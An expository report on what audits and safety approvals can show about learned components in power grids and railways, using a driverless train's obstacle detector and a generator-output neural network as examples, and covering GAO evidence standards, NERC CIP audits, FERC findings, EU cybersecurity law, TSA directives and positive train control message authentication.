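# Audit evidence for the behaviour of learned components in power grids and railways

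## What an audit can show and what a learned component does

Public authorities supervise power grids and railways closely because a failure in either can injure people or cut off a whole region. Companies that run them must open their records to auditors, and a railway needs official permission before a new kind of train can carry passengers. This supervision developed for equipment in which engineers had written every rule, such as an interlocking that prevents two conflicting train routes from being set at once, or a relay that opens a circuit breaker when the current exceeds a set level.

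A fitting process derives a learned component's input-output behaviour from data; no programmer writes its rules. The examples throughout are an obstacle detector on a driverless regional train and a neural network that proposes generator outputs to the staff of a grid control room. "Behaviour" here means what a component outputs across its operating domain, which is the full set of conditions in which its operator may use it. These conditions include speed, light and weather for the train, and load and the state of the lines for the grid. An auditor can learn a lot about the organisation around such a component, and about the file that holds it, without learning how the component behaves.

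### Audit, conformity assessment, safety case and approval

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit of an AI system as a structured process that assesses an entity's past or present behaviour against predefined standards or regulations. These can be laws, technical specifications or voluntary principles. Much audit practice, though, concerns organisations more than machines. The international guideline, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), deals with how an organisation assigns responsibilities, plans its work and checks it, although auditors can also apply it elsewhere.

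Conformity assessment is a wider term than audit. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as the process of demonstrating whether specified requirements are fulfilled. It includes testing, inspection and certification, and the maker, the buyer or an independent body may carry it out. For example, a laboratory that drives a train towards dummies on a test track and compares the detection rate with a specified minimum is doing conformity assessment, but not an audit.

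A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The argument matters as much as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a recent safety case for an AI system because it places evidence directly under a claim, with no reasoning to connect them. For the obstacle detector, the claim might be that the train stops for people on the track, and the evidence might be a test report. Engineers then have to explain why results from a test track in June hold for a branch line in November. They are supposed to start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they scrap the system. Writing it afterwards to justify a decision already made produces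 what safety engineers call "paper safety".

Safety approval is a decision by a legally empowered authority to let a system enter service, often with conditions on route, speed or weather. The authority usually relies on the safety case and on the report of an independent assessor, a person or body outside the development team who examines the safety evidence. The approval itself adds no new evidence. Railways rely heavily on approval before service, while grid operators mostly face recurring audits against mandatory standards.

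### Audit evidence and reasonable assurance

Audit evidence consists of the records, test results and observations from which an auditor concludes whether a system or an organisation meets a stated requirement. *Government Auditing Standards*, the rulebook of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, gives a careful official account of such evidence. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025. GAO wrote it for audits of public programmes and public money, and it is not used to approve trains. But its tests of evidence hardly depend on the subject, so they also work well for power grids and railways.

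Audit evidence must be sufficient and appropriate. It is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, which GAO divides into relevance, validity and reliability.

Suppose a supplier reports that its obstacle detector found the obstacle in 99.5% of 40,000 test images (all figures here are invented).

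- **Relevance** is the logical connection between the evidence and the question. If the question is about people on the track at night and the images show fallen trees by day, the connection is thin.
- **Validity** is whether the evidence represents what it purports to represent. If the 40,000 images are frames from 40 video clips, the supplier has tested 40 encounters with an obstacle and photographed each one a thousand times.
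- **Reliability** is whether the result holds up when somebody measures again or looks for support. An auditor who reruns the test should get the same 99.5%, and cannot even try if the supplier kept no record of which version it tested.

GAO states that a large volume of evidence does not make up for a weakness in any of these. This matters for learned components because test images are easy to collect in large numbers.

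The reliability of evidence also depends on its source. GAO ranks an auditor's own direct examination above evidence obtained indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party above evidence from the audited organisation's management. When auditors use the organisation's own information, they should find out what its officials did to ensure it was reliable. This is especially important for learned components, because the developer often holds the data, the model and the test equipment. If the evidence remains weak, an auditor can look for independent corroboration, narrow the audit's scope so that the weak evidence is not needed, or report the conclusion with the limitation. For the detector, narrowing the scope might mean drawing a conclusion only about daylight.

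An auditor usually needs reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. GAO's attestation rules, which apply when an auditor reports on a statement that someone else is responsible for, describe three kinds of engagement. In an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance and gives an opinion. In a review, the auditor does less work, obtains limited assurance, and reports only whether the statement needs any material change. In the third kind, the auditor carries out an agreed list of procedures and reports the findings without giving an opinion.

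Reasonable assurance is not expressed as a percentage and should not be confused with a failure rate. For performance audits, GAO's *Chapter 7*, from an older edition of the standards, ties it to whether the evidence is sufficient and appropriate to support the auditor's conclusions. It therefore depends on what the conclusion is. An auditor may have reasonable assurance that a detector missed 12 of 1,000 test obstacles (again an invented figure), but would need other evidence for a conclusion about next winter's service.

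### The obstacle detector

The detector is a perception component, a learned component that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings or of the system's own state. It takes in images and other sensor readings and outputs a statement such as "person on the track, 400 metres ahead". Another part of the train then decides whether to brake.

The grade of automation (GoA) determines how much depends on that statement. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an account of a German research project on driverless regional trains, describes the scale. At GoA 1 a driver runs the train with technical help in a few situations, such as brake control. At GoA 2 the train runs automatically between stops, while the driver starts it and works the doors. At GoA 3 there is no driver, but an attendant on board works the doors and can take over the driving. At GoA 4 no driving staff are on board, though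 a control centre can intervene.

The important step here is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, when on-board automation must take over all the driver's tasks, including watching the track (Thomas and Conrad, 2025, *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*). Driverless metros already exist, but they run in a protected environment. A regional line has level crossings, trees, animals and people taking short cuts.

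Thomas and Conrad list typical safety goals for such systems. The train should recognise dangerous objects in its clearance envelope (the space it sweeps through), and people in that space or close enough for the rush of air to pull them in. It should also avoid unjustified emergency braking. These goals conflict, because a detector that reacts to fainter signs of an obstacle will usually also react to more shadows and plastic bags.

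Failing to detect a person can lead to a death, and so can detecting them too late. A train travelling at 120 km/h needs roughly 550 metres to stop, assuming it brakes at one metre per second squared. False alarms are less serious, but hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and a line where trains keep stopping unnecessarily is of little use.

### The network that proposes generator outputs

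The grid example is a planning component, a learned component that proposes or selects actions. Generators must at every moment supply what customers consume plus what the wires lose as heat. Many combinations of generator outputs achieve that balance. Some cost more than others, and some would overload a line or push the voltage out of its permitted range. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest combination that respects all the limits. In a simplified form it reads:

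- choose the outputs p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of the n generators so that the total cost c₁(p₁) + c₂(p₂) + … + cₙ(pₙ) is as low as possible;
- total output must equal demand plus losses;
- each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output;
- the flow on each line must stay within the line's rating.

The last condition is the difficult one because electricity spreads over all available paths according to physical laws, so a change at one generator alters flows all over the network. Solving the full problem, with voltages included, takes a lot of computing time on a large grid, and operators want new solutions as wind and demand change. A neural network trained on many solved cases can produce a proposed solution much faster.

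A measure of average error gives the same score to two errors of equal size, even if one only adds cost and the other overloads a line. Suppose town B needs 300 megawatts (MW). A generator at A produces at €20 per megawatt-hour, another at B produces at €50, and the single line from A to B can carry 200 MW. Ignoring losses, the best answer is 200 MW from A and 100 MW from B, at €9,000 an hour. If the neural network errs by 15 MW and proposes 185 MW from A and 115 MW from B, the only effect is that the hour costs €450 more. An error of the same size in the other direction, with 215 MW from A and 85 MW from B, makes the hour look €450 cheaper but loads the line 7.5% above its rating.

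On a real grid, an overloaded line heats up and sags. If protective equipment disconnects it, the power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also overload, and in the worst case a large area loses power. It helps that control room staff see the proposal before they act on it, but they can't spot a 15 MW overload among thousands of lines by eye, so they need a separate calculation to catch it.

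In the grid example, an engineer can compute the flows from a proposed set of outputs and compare them with the limits, but the railway example has no comparable formula for "there is a person on the track". Thomas and Conrad note that detection and classification are hard to formalise, which is why engineers turned to machine learning for them.

### How training produces behaviour

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Its inputs are also numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the demand at each point of the grid. What the network computes depends on its parameters, the numbers it multiplies by and adds, of which there may be millions.

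Training sets these parameters. A developer collects examples, each with an input x and a desired output y, such as a photograph and the outline of the person in it. The training program runs an input through the network, measures how far the output lies from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. It repeats this many times over. Written compactly, it searches for parameters θ that make

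(1/n) · [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

small, where f is the network, n is the number of examples and L, the loss, measures the gap on one of them.

The formula is an average, so rare cases have little effect on it. If one training image in 10,000 shows a person lying across the rails (an invented proportion), a detector that misses every such person has an error rate only 0.01 percentage points higher than one that finds them all. The formula also covers only the examples the developer collected. If none of them shows fog, the finished network will still produce an output for a foggy image, and its calculations may not distinguish that output from a well-founded one. Thomas and Conrad likewise point out that training data often serve as an implicit specification of the task, which leaves room for ambiguity, bias and gaps.

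Reviewers therefore learn less about a neural network's behaviour from checking its code than they would with ordinary software. They can confirm that the code carries out the chain of arithmetic correctly, but the same code with parameters learned from a different set of photographs will be a different detector. Thomas and Conrad describe how this weakens two standard techniques. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but they cannot practically trace "recognise people" to particular parameter values. They also measure how much of the code their tests have run, since untested code may contain unintended functions. In a neural network, one randomly chosen input can run most of the code, so a single photograph can produce a high coverage figure.

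Engineers can check whether a parameter file has been altered by computing a short fingerprint of it, known as a hash, and comparing it with the hash of the approved version. Any alteration will almost certainly change the hash. Scaramuzza and colleagues go further with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove to an auditor that the approved model produced a certain output from approved input data, while keeping the model itself secret. These checks are useful because test results provide little evidence about a train in service unless it carries the version that the laboratory tested. But the proof establishes where the output came from, not whether it is correct. If the approved detector misses people in fog, an exact copy will miss them too. Scaramuzza and colleagues also cite the Volkswagen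 emissions scandal of 2015, which a matching hash would not have exposed because the same software ran in tests and on the road but behaved differently in each.

### Three claims an audit might support

An audit of a learned component can support the claim that a procedure exists, that a control is in place, or that the component behaves as required. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another, particularly when there is a lot of it.

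For example, the railway has a written rule that staff must test every new version of the obstacle detector on a fixed library of recordings before release, and that a named engineer must sign the result. The auditor reads the rule, confirms that management approved it, and finds that it names the responsible people and the pass mark. This evidence is enough to show that a procedure exists, but it doesn't show whether the detector recognises a person in dark clothing at dusk. That would remain unknown even if staff had followed the rule exactly, because the library may contain no recordings made at dusk.

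One control protects the generator network's parameter file. Only two engineers can change the file, and the control room's computer compares its hash with the approved one at every start. The auditor inspects the access list, watches a start, and tries an altered file, which the computer rejects. Logs for the whole year contain no mismatch. The auditor can conclude that the control is in place and works. But this evidence gives no indication of whether the network will propose outputs that overload a neighbouring line when one line is out for repair and the wind is unusually strong, a combination absent from the training cases.

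GAO's three-step scale for controls does not quite match these claims. Auditors can assess a control's design (whether it could achieve its objective), its implementation (whether it exists and is in operation) and its operating effectiveness (whether people or machines applied it consistently at the relevant times). The scale is stricter than a check that a procedure exists, since a badly designed procedure fails at the first step. But for a control such as the hash comparison, even an assessment of operating effectiveness covers only the control, not the network's proposals.

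An auditor could reasonably treat the obstacle detector as a control against the risk of collision and apply the scale to it directly, but would still need evidence of the detector's behaviour to assess its design. Under GAO's rules, a control cannot operate effectively unless its design is effective, and a detector's design is effective only if the detector can recognise people and objects in time across its whole operating domain.

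## How power grid audits collect evidence

A North American company that owns or operates part of the high-voltage grid must follow reliability standards and show auditors that it does. Many of these standards cover planning and operating the grid, while the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the security of the computers and buildings it depends on. A server that runs the generator network would most likely come up in a CIP audit. NERC, which writes the standards, has published a guide to the evidence requests, so an engineer can work out beforehand what the auditor will receive.

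### FERC, NERC and the regional entities

Section 215 of the US Federal Power Act lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to set and enforce reliability standards, and FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains how they divide the work. NERC writes the standards. Once FERC has reviewed and approved a standard, it binds the companies on NERC's register, most of which own or run equipment at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC delegates monitoring and enforcement to six regional entities, such as Texas RE, which carry out compliance audits. FERC's own staff have also led Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) audits every year since fiscal year 2016.

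FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008, and NERC has revised them repeatedly since. The latest revision adapts them to virtualisation, the practice of running several simulated computers on one physical machine. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved eleven modified standards on March 19, 2026, but companies do not have to follow them yet. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the start date as April 1, 2028, but also as the first day of the first calendar quarter that falls 24 months after May 26, 2026, which would be July 1, 2028.

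### From a requirement to a finding

Each standard contains numbered requirements, and each requirement has a measure, which describes the kind of evidence that would show compliance. NERC combines the two in an audit worksheet. Its September 2023 draft *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* for CIP-007-7, the new version of the standard on system security, shows the format. Under each requirement and its measure, the company explains in its own words how it complies and lists its documents with their versions, dates and relevant pages. The auditor's checks come next, with space for notes.

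The worksheet has no legal force, and compliance depends only on the wording of the standard. The worksheet's examples of evidence are not exhaustive. An auditor may ask for more, and a company that supplies every example may still be in breach.

To collect the documents, auditors use a spreadsheet called the CIP Evidence Request Tool. Each regional entity used to send out its own request, which was a nuisance for companies that operate in several regions. The January 2026 edition of NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes the procedure:

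1. The regional entity sends a notification letter that sets the schedule and format for evidence.
2. The company answers the Level 1 requests. It fills in inventories of its computers, network boundaries, people with access, purchases and security incidents, and hands over its written programmes and procedures.
3. The audit team selects samples from the inventories.
4. The company answers the Level 2 requests, which call for detailed evidence that it applied its procedures to the sampled items.
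5. The audit team compares the evidence with the requirements and records its findings.

Every request has a code. For example, CIP-002-5.1a-R1-L1-03 is the third Level 1 request under requirement R1 of CIP-002, version 5.1a. Written procedures from Level 1 can show that a procedure exists, and Level 2 evidence can show that a control is in place. The tool has no further level for evidence of how a component behaves.

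Sampling limits how much of a company's equipment the auditors examine closely. If an inventory lists 400 computers and the team selects 30 at random (invented figures), each computer has a 7.5% chance of selection. Some requests also name particular dates. If the team leaves the date field blank, the evidence has to cover the whole monitoring period.

The audit team draws its samples from lists of items such as devices, people and purchases. To learn how the generator network behaves, the team would have to sample grid conditions, such as hot afternoons with one line out of service. The tool has no inventory of those conditions, so a larger sample from the existing lists would not help.

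The guide's advice on evidence quality consists of four headings, "Letterhead", "Structure", "Approvals" and "Change History". These help an auditor establish who issued a document and which version is current, but they are much narrower than GAO's tests of relevance, validity and reliability. However, the guide is only a manual for a spreadsheet. In the audits FERC led in 2025, its staff interviewed employees, watched demonstrations and inspected equipment on site, as well as reading documents, and they evaluated the evidence for sufficiency, appropriateness and validity.

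The worksheet has a box for the finding on each requirement, and separate boxes for areas of concern, recommendations and positive observations. An auditor who doubted the generator network's proposals could record an area of concern, but would have to identify a requirement that the company had broken to report noncompliance.

### System hardening under CIP-007

System hardening means closing off unneeded ways into a computer. Requirement R1 of CIP-007-7 covers it for high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones. Companies assign these ratings themselves under CIP-002, using criteria that reflect how much harm the loss or misuse of a system could do to the grid.

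R1 requires the company to document and implement one or more processes for hardening. Under Part 1.1, the company must disable or prevent any network access that a system does not need. It can show this with a list of the system's open ports (numbered channels through which programs receive network traffic) and the reason each must stay open. Firewall settings can also serve as evidence. Under NERC's worksheet, the auditor verifies that the process exists and that the company carried it out.

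Suppose the audit team samples a workstation in a control room. The company submits its written process, a scan showing five open ports, and a list that justifies four of them. The fifth belongs to a printing service that the manufacturer left switched on. The auditor compares the scan with the list and asks about the fifth port. If the company can't justify it, the auditor has grounds to report potential noncompliance, even if no intruder ever used the port.

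Part 1.1 applies "per system capability", which excuses a company where a device cannot block the access. FERC calls this exception "self-implementing", meaning that companies can apply it without asking first. Its order also responds to concerns about the phrase. Under the draft worksheet, when a company relies on the exception, the auditor verifies that it put other protective measures in place.

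Part 1.2 covers physical sockets, such as USB ports, that staff do not need for network connections, commands or removable storage. The company can disable them in the settings, lock them or put up a sign, and the auditor checks the protection on each device. Part 1.3 applies where one physical machine hosts several virtual machines. A virtual machine that belongs to a medium- or high-impact system may not share processor or memory with one that does not, because an attacker might exploit a flaw in the shared hardware to move between them. Configuration records are enough to show that the two do not share these resources.

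CIP-007-6, which is in force until 2028, already contains the duties on network access and physical ports, but not the one on shared hardware.

### The generator network in the same audit

The company must first decide whether the server that runs the generator network falls under the CIP standards. The main test is whether the loss, degradation or misuse of a computer would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. If control room staff act on a new proposal every five minutes, the server probably meets this test. The company might argue that it doesn't, because staff review each proposal and a separate calculation catches overloads. The definition disregards redundancy in the affected equipment, so a second server would make no difference, but it is less clear whether human review would.

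A server that fails the 15-minute test may still have to be hardened. If it sits on the same protected network as a high-impact system, it counts as a "Protected Cyber Asset" and takes on that system's rating. A server outside both categories may be left out of the inventory. One Level 1 request covers devices that the company considered and excluded, and the company can answer it by explaining its reasoning. That explanation may be all the auditor receives about a neural network running on such a server.

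Suppose the company does list the server. Its entry in the inventory of computers might look like this, with all values invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | ecc-opt1 |
| Classification | BES Cyber Asset |
| Impact rating | High |
| Associated with a control centre | TRUE |
| Vendor remote access | TRUE |
| Activation date | 2026-02-10 |
| Device function | Application Server |
| Manufacturer | Example Computers |
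| Model | EC-4400 |
| Operating system | Linux, with version number |

In NERC's inventory, the "Model" field refers to the hardware. NERC's example is "1202C", a device from the manufacturer Arbiter. The list of device functions has 21 named entries and "Other", and none of them distinguishes a server that runs a neural network from one that runs ordinary software. No field covers the parameter file, the training data or the network's error rate. The parameters are still part of the audited asset, because NERC's glossary defines a Cyber Asset as a programmable device including its hardware, software and data.

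If the audit team samples the server, the company provides the scan and the list of ports. One port might receive measurements from the grid, another might send proposals to the control room, and a third might let administrators log in. The vendor may also have left a fourth open for remote diagnosis, in which case the auditor will ask whether the company needs it. The company also provides proof that the USB sockets are locked and, once CIP-007-7 applies, that the server does not share its processor with a less important machine.

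This evidence is somewhat relevant to behaviour, because an intruder who can't reach the server will find it harder to replace the parameter file or feed the network false measurements. However, it doesn't include proposed outputs or calculations of line flows. The network could repeat the overload from the earlier two-town example every afternoon on a perfectly secured server, and the auditor would have no reason to report noncompliance with R1.

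CIP-007 requires a company to evaluate new security patches from the sources it monitors at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, the company must install the applicable patches or adopt a dated plan for dealing with the weakness. The standard sets no deadline for installing new model parameters that prevent a line overload, because they correct a wrong answer and not a security weakness. The company's change records might not reveal such an update either. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can change how a model behaves without changing the baseline that CIP-010 requires.

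The worksheet allows requests for further evidence, so an auditor could ask for the network's test results. But these would not help the auditor decide whether the company had closed an unneeded port, so they would not be relevant to the requirement in GAO's sense.

### What FERC's auditors found

FERC's 2025 report covers audits its staff completed between October 2024 and September 2025. Most of the companies' procedures met the mandatory requirements, but the auditors found potential noncompliance and drew three lessons from it.

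One lesson concerned companies that had given their control centres too low an impact rating. A control centre that operates generators rates at least medium impact if their combined capacity reaches 1,500 MW within one interconnection. Some companies had left small resources connected to local distribution networks out of this total. In one case, there were more than 500 of these, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes. Such an error also matters for a learned component, because the rating determines which CIP requirements apply to the server that runs it.

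FERC also found companies that relied on contractors without checking their work. One contractor never updated a company's firewall rules as it was supposed to, so unnecessary connections stayed open. A vendor missed a door access system test that companies must carry out at least every 24 months. Another company let a contractor scan for weaknesses, interpret the results and decide which to fix first, and took no part in the analysis. In all these cases the company remained responsible. A grid operator that buys its generator network from a supplier would similarly remain responsible for its CIP duties, but those duties do not include checking the quality of the network's proposals.

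The third lesson was that companies may struggle to show that cloud services comply with the CIP standards, which could be a serious obstacle for a learned component that runs on a supplier's computers. NERC wrote the original standards before cloud services existed, and the versions in force in 2025 did not mention them. A company must record the operating system, software and patches on a system, but cloud providers often conceal these details. It must also show that people with access have passed background checks, which it may be unable to confirm for a provider's employees. FERC's staff concluded that companies were unlikely to be able to demonstrate compliance for cloud systems that control access to high- or medium-impact equipment. Some vendors had nevertheless advertised their services as CIP compliant. A generator network in the cloud could therefore fail a CIP audit however good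 its proposals were.

FERC has since published a 2026 edition. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, the report came out on October 13, 2026, and again contains three lessons. Some owners had started commercial operation of new solar, wind or battery plants before registering them or rating their computers. One had run above the registration threshold for more than a year. Elsewhere, an affiliate or contractor controlled several companies' generators from one place. Together, the generators met the criteria for medium impact, but each company had rated its own systems low impact.

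The remaining lesson concerns AI directly. Auditors found that AI tools were increasingly embedded in networks subject to CIP and generally under control, although companies handled the tools' access differently. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* notes that FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the report calls "super intelligence" tools. FERC connects them with requirements R4, R5 and R6 of CIP-004, which cover granting, reviewing and removing access to systems and sensitive information. It therefore treats an AI tool mainly as something that can gain access, much like an employee or a contractor. For the generator network, an auditor could use these requirements to ask who can log in to the server or read its data. The requirements do not cover the quality of the network's answers, and the report creates no new standard.

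### Standards that examine behaviour

Grid audits collect some evidence of how systems behave, although little of it comes from CIP. Under CIP, the 24-month test of door access systems checks whether they work, and FERC's auditors watched some computers in operation. The stronger examples are in the planning and operating standards, three of which require a company to compare what a system does with what it should do, or what a calculation predicts with what happened.

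PRC-012 covers remedial action schemes (RAS), which are automatic systems that detect "predetermined System conditions" and respond, for example by disconnecting a generator when a particular line fails. The owner of a scheme must take part in a functional test "to verify the overall RAS performance" at least once every six calendar years, or every twelve if the scheme has limited impact. At least once every five years, a planning coordinator, an organisation that studies the future grid, must evaluate whether the scheme still handles the conditions it was designed for and whether it interferes with other protection. If a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner normally has 120 days to analyse what happened. Dated test records and the documented analysis of a correct operation in service both count as evidence.

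PRC-012 does not apply to the generator network as long as the network only makes proposals to staff. It might apply if the company let the network change generator outputs automatically after a line failure. This is uncertain because the word "predetermined" does not fit well with a network that responds to any combination of load and line flows.

A functional test would also reveal less about the network than about a conventional scheme. A scheme that reads three on/off signals has eight possible input combinations, and engineers could test them all. A hypothetical network that reads 2,000 measurements has far too many combinations to test. If it gives the right answer for eight of them, the company still needs an argument for why it should do so for the rest. Six years between tests is also long for a component that its developer may retrain every few months.

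TOP-010 covers the calculations behind real-time assessments, in which a transmission operator evaluates the present state of the grid and what would happen if a line or generator failed. Another standard requires such an assessment at least every 30 minutes. TOP-010 requires the operator to implement a procedure for "the quality of analysis used in its Real-time Assessments", including criteria for judging that quality, a way of indicating it, and actions to take when problems arise. The operator must also have a procedure for the quality of the incoming data.

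This duty would apply to a neural network that carried out part of the assessment, such as estimating the flow on every line after an outage. A network that only proposes generator outputs does not carry out the assessment, although that distinction would be hard to maintain if staff took a proposal as proof that no line was overloaded. To show compliance, the operator can provide its written procedure and dated logs or similar records showing that staff followed it.

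How much an auditor can learn from those logs depends on the criteria the operator chooses. One operator could recalculate every tenth estimate with the full physical equations, record the difference and alert staff if it exceeded 2% of a line's rating (both figures are invented). A year of such logs would be useful evidence of behaviour. Another operator might only record whether the program finished without an error message. It would also have a procedure and logs, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from them about whether the estimates were right. The standard sets no numerical pass mark that would rule this out, so an auditor may have to argue that the criterion does not measure quality at all.

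MOD-033 requires planning coordinators to compare their computer models with "actual system behavior" at least once every 24 months. They simulate a past state of the grid and compare the result with recorded data. They also simulate a real disturbance, such as the sudden loss of a generator, and compare the simulated response with the measured one. If no suitable disturbance occurred in that period, they use the next one. Each coordinator writes its own guidelines on what counts as an unacceptable difference and how to resolve it. The evidence is the documented process and records of the comparisons.

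A learned component would come under MOD-033 if it formed part of a planning model, for example by predicting how a wind farm responds to a drop in voltage. The comparison would then test its predictions against measurements, but only as part of the whole model, where errors can cancel each other out. The standard does not apply directly to the generator network, but that network learned from cases solved on a model of the grid. If that model misrepresents how power divides between two lines, the training solutions will contain the same error. A MOD-033 comparison might reveal the error if the training cases came from the planning model. The comparison uses a real disturbance, but one every two years is little evidence for a component that has to work in all conditions.

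FERC has also recommended a check on behaviour outside reliability audits. Its 2026 enforcement report advises companies that use AI in energy trading to audit the resulting strategies and routinely back-test them on past market data. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) describes the aim as preventing market manipulation. A grid operator could test its generator network similarly by running it on last year's load and outages and calculating the resulting line flows. But FERC's advice is not binding, and it is addressed to traders rather than control rooms. NERC's white paper on AI and the work at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, are also guidance that auditors cannot enforce.

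### Cybersecurity audits in Europe

NIS2, a 2022 directive covering energy and many other sectors, is one of the two main laws through which the European Union regulates the cybersecurity of its power grids. It requires companies to manage cybersecurity risks and to have procedures for assessing whether their measures are effective. National authorities supervise the most important companies. They can inspect sites, order independent audits, scan systems for weaknesses and demand evidence that a company has put its security policies into practice. Each member state writes the directive into its own law, so there is no exact European counterpart to NERC's single spreadsheet.

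The network code on cybersecurity, an EU regulation from 2024, adds rules for companies whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries. It sorts them by the potential impact of an attack, requires regular risk assessments, and sets minimum controls for high-impact companies. Critical-impact companies must meet stricter controls and be able to demonstrate compliance, for example through an independent security audit.

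For the generator network, European auditors would probably receive much the same material as their North American colleagues, including risk assessments, access records and scan results. A European risk assessment could consider an attacker feeding the network false measurements, and the company might then test how the network's proposals change. That test would provide evidence of the network's behaviour, but only under attack. The network could also overload a line because its training cases included no similar outage. Such an error involves no security breach, and neither law clearly requires the company to look for it.

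## How railway audits and safety approvals collect evidence

Railways undergo separate security audits and safety approvals. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inspects how railroads protect their computers from attack, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) decides whether a new train control system may enter service. The European Union also separates the two. NIS2 covers cybersecurity for both railways and power grids, while other laws govern the approval of trains. An obstacle detector could need both. The safety approval addresses the detector's behaviour more directly, because the applicant must explain how the system could contribute to an accident and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

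### TSA's cybersecurity directives

TSA imposes its rail cybersecurity rules through security directives, which it can issue in an emergency without first inviting public comment. TSA's *Issuance of Security Directive 1580/82-2022-01C* (2024) requires a covered railroad to identify its Critical Cyber Systems, broadly those whose compromise could disrupt operations. The railroad must then write a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan explaining how it will separate its office network from the one that runs trains, restrict access, detect intruders and install security patches. After TSA approves the plan, TSA inspectors check whether the railroad follows it. Two railroads can therefore face different checks, whereas NERC's auditors apply the same written requirements to every company with equally rated systems.

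The railroad must also have a plan for assessing whether these measures work. Every year it sends TSA an update to the plan for approval and a report on the previous year's results. According to the security company Dragos, the assessments include a review that compares network traffic and system logs with the railroad's documentation. They can also include penetration tests, in which testers try to move from the office network into the equipment that runs trains. Such a test is better evidence than a written procedure because it records what happened when the testers attacked the system.

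A detector that can stop a train would probably count as a Critical Cyber System, since an intruder who made it report obstacles everywhere could stop the line. The railroad proposes the list of critical systems, but TSA can add to it. An inspector would then ask who can change the detector's parameter file, whether malicious software on an office computer could reach it, and how soon the railroad installs patches. A penetration tester might try to replace the file. If the attempt failed, the railroad would have good evidence that the detector is hard to tamper with.

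The 2024 edition of the directive expired on May 2, 2025, but the series has continued. According to PolicyRisk's *TSA Seeks Feedback on Bus and Train Cyber Security Reporting* (2026), which summarizes an April 2026 TSA notice, the series covers 73 owners and operators.

In November 2024, TSA proposed replacing these temporary orders with a permanent regulation (*Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, 2024). Covered railroads would compare their security with a target profile every year, maintain an implementation plan much like the current one, and have a plan for annual assessments and audits. TSA also asked whether new software on critical systems should have to follow "secure by design" principles.

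The proposal has not become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published on June 26, describes it as unfinished and estimates that it would cover 73 freight railroads and 34 passenger railroads and public transport agencies. TSA does not seem to be prioritizing the rule. The *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) from DHS, TSA's parent department, lists three rules that TSA planned to issue in the fiscal year ending in September 2026, and the rail cybersecurity rule is not among them.

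### Positive train control and its keys

Positive train control (PTC) is an American system that automatically stops a train when its driver fails to prevent certain kinds of accident. Congress made it mandatory on many main lines in 2008, after a head-on collision in California killed 25 people. PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, unauthorised entry into work zones, and movement through a switch (a set of points) left in the wrong position. The law does not require it to detect a fallen tree or a person on the track.

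A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the line and follows the train's position. A central office tells it how far the train may go, and radio units beside the track report the state of signals and switches. The computer calculates the train's stopping distance and applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down in time.

This arrangement depends on the radio messages. Someone who could imitate a trackside unit might report a switch as correctly set when it isn't. Federal rule 49 CFR 236.1033 therefore requires cryptographic integrity and authentication for all wireless messages between the office, trackside and onboard parts of a PTC system. The railroad can choose among approved methods, and a common one works like this:

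1. The trackside unit and the train share a secret number, the key k.
2. The unit writes a message m, such as "switch 14 set for the main track", and includes the time. From m and k it calculates a short code, t = MAC(k, m), where MAC stands for message authentication code.
3. It transmits m and t, but not k.
4. The train calculates MAC(k, m) for the message it received. It accepts the message only if the result equals t and the time is recent.

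An attacker without the key can only guess the code. If t is, for example, 32 bits long, each guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. The time in the message prevents an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again an hour later, when the switch may have moved.

Section 236.1033 also contains duties for the keys themselves:

- The railroad must use an algorithm approved by the US standards institute NIST or by a similar body that FRA accepts.
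- It may distribute keys by hand, automatically or by a mixture of the two.
- It must revoke a key if an unauthorised person learns it, or when the algorithm reaches the end of the lifespan that the standards body has set.
- It must protect readable keys from disclosure, alteration and substitution, and put a tamper-resistant mechanism between them and anyone who might want access.

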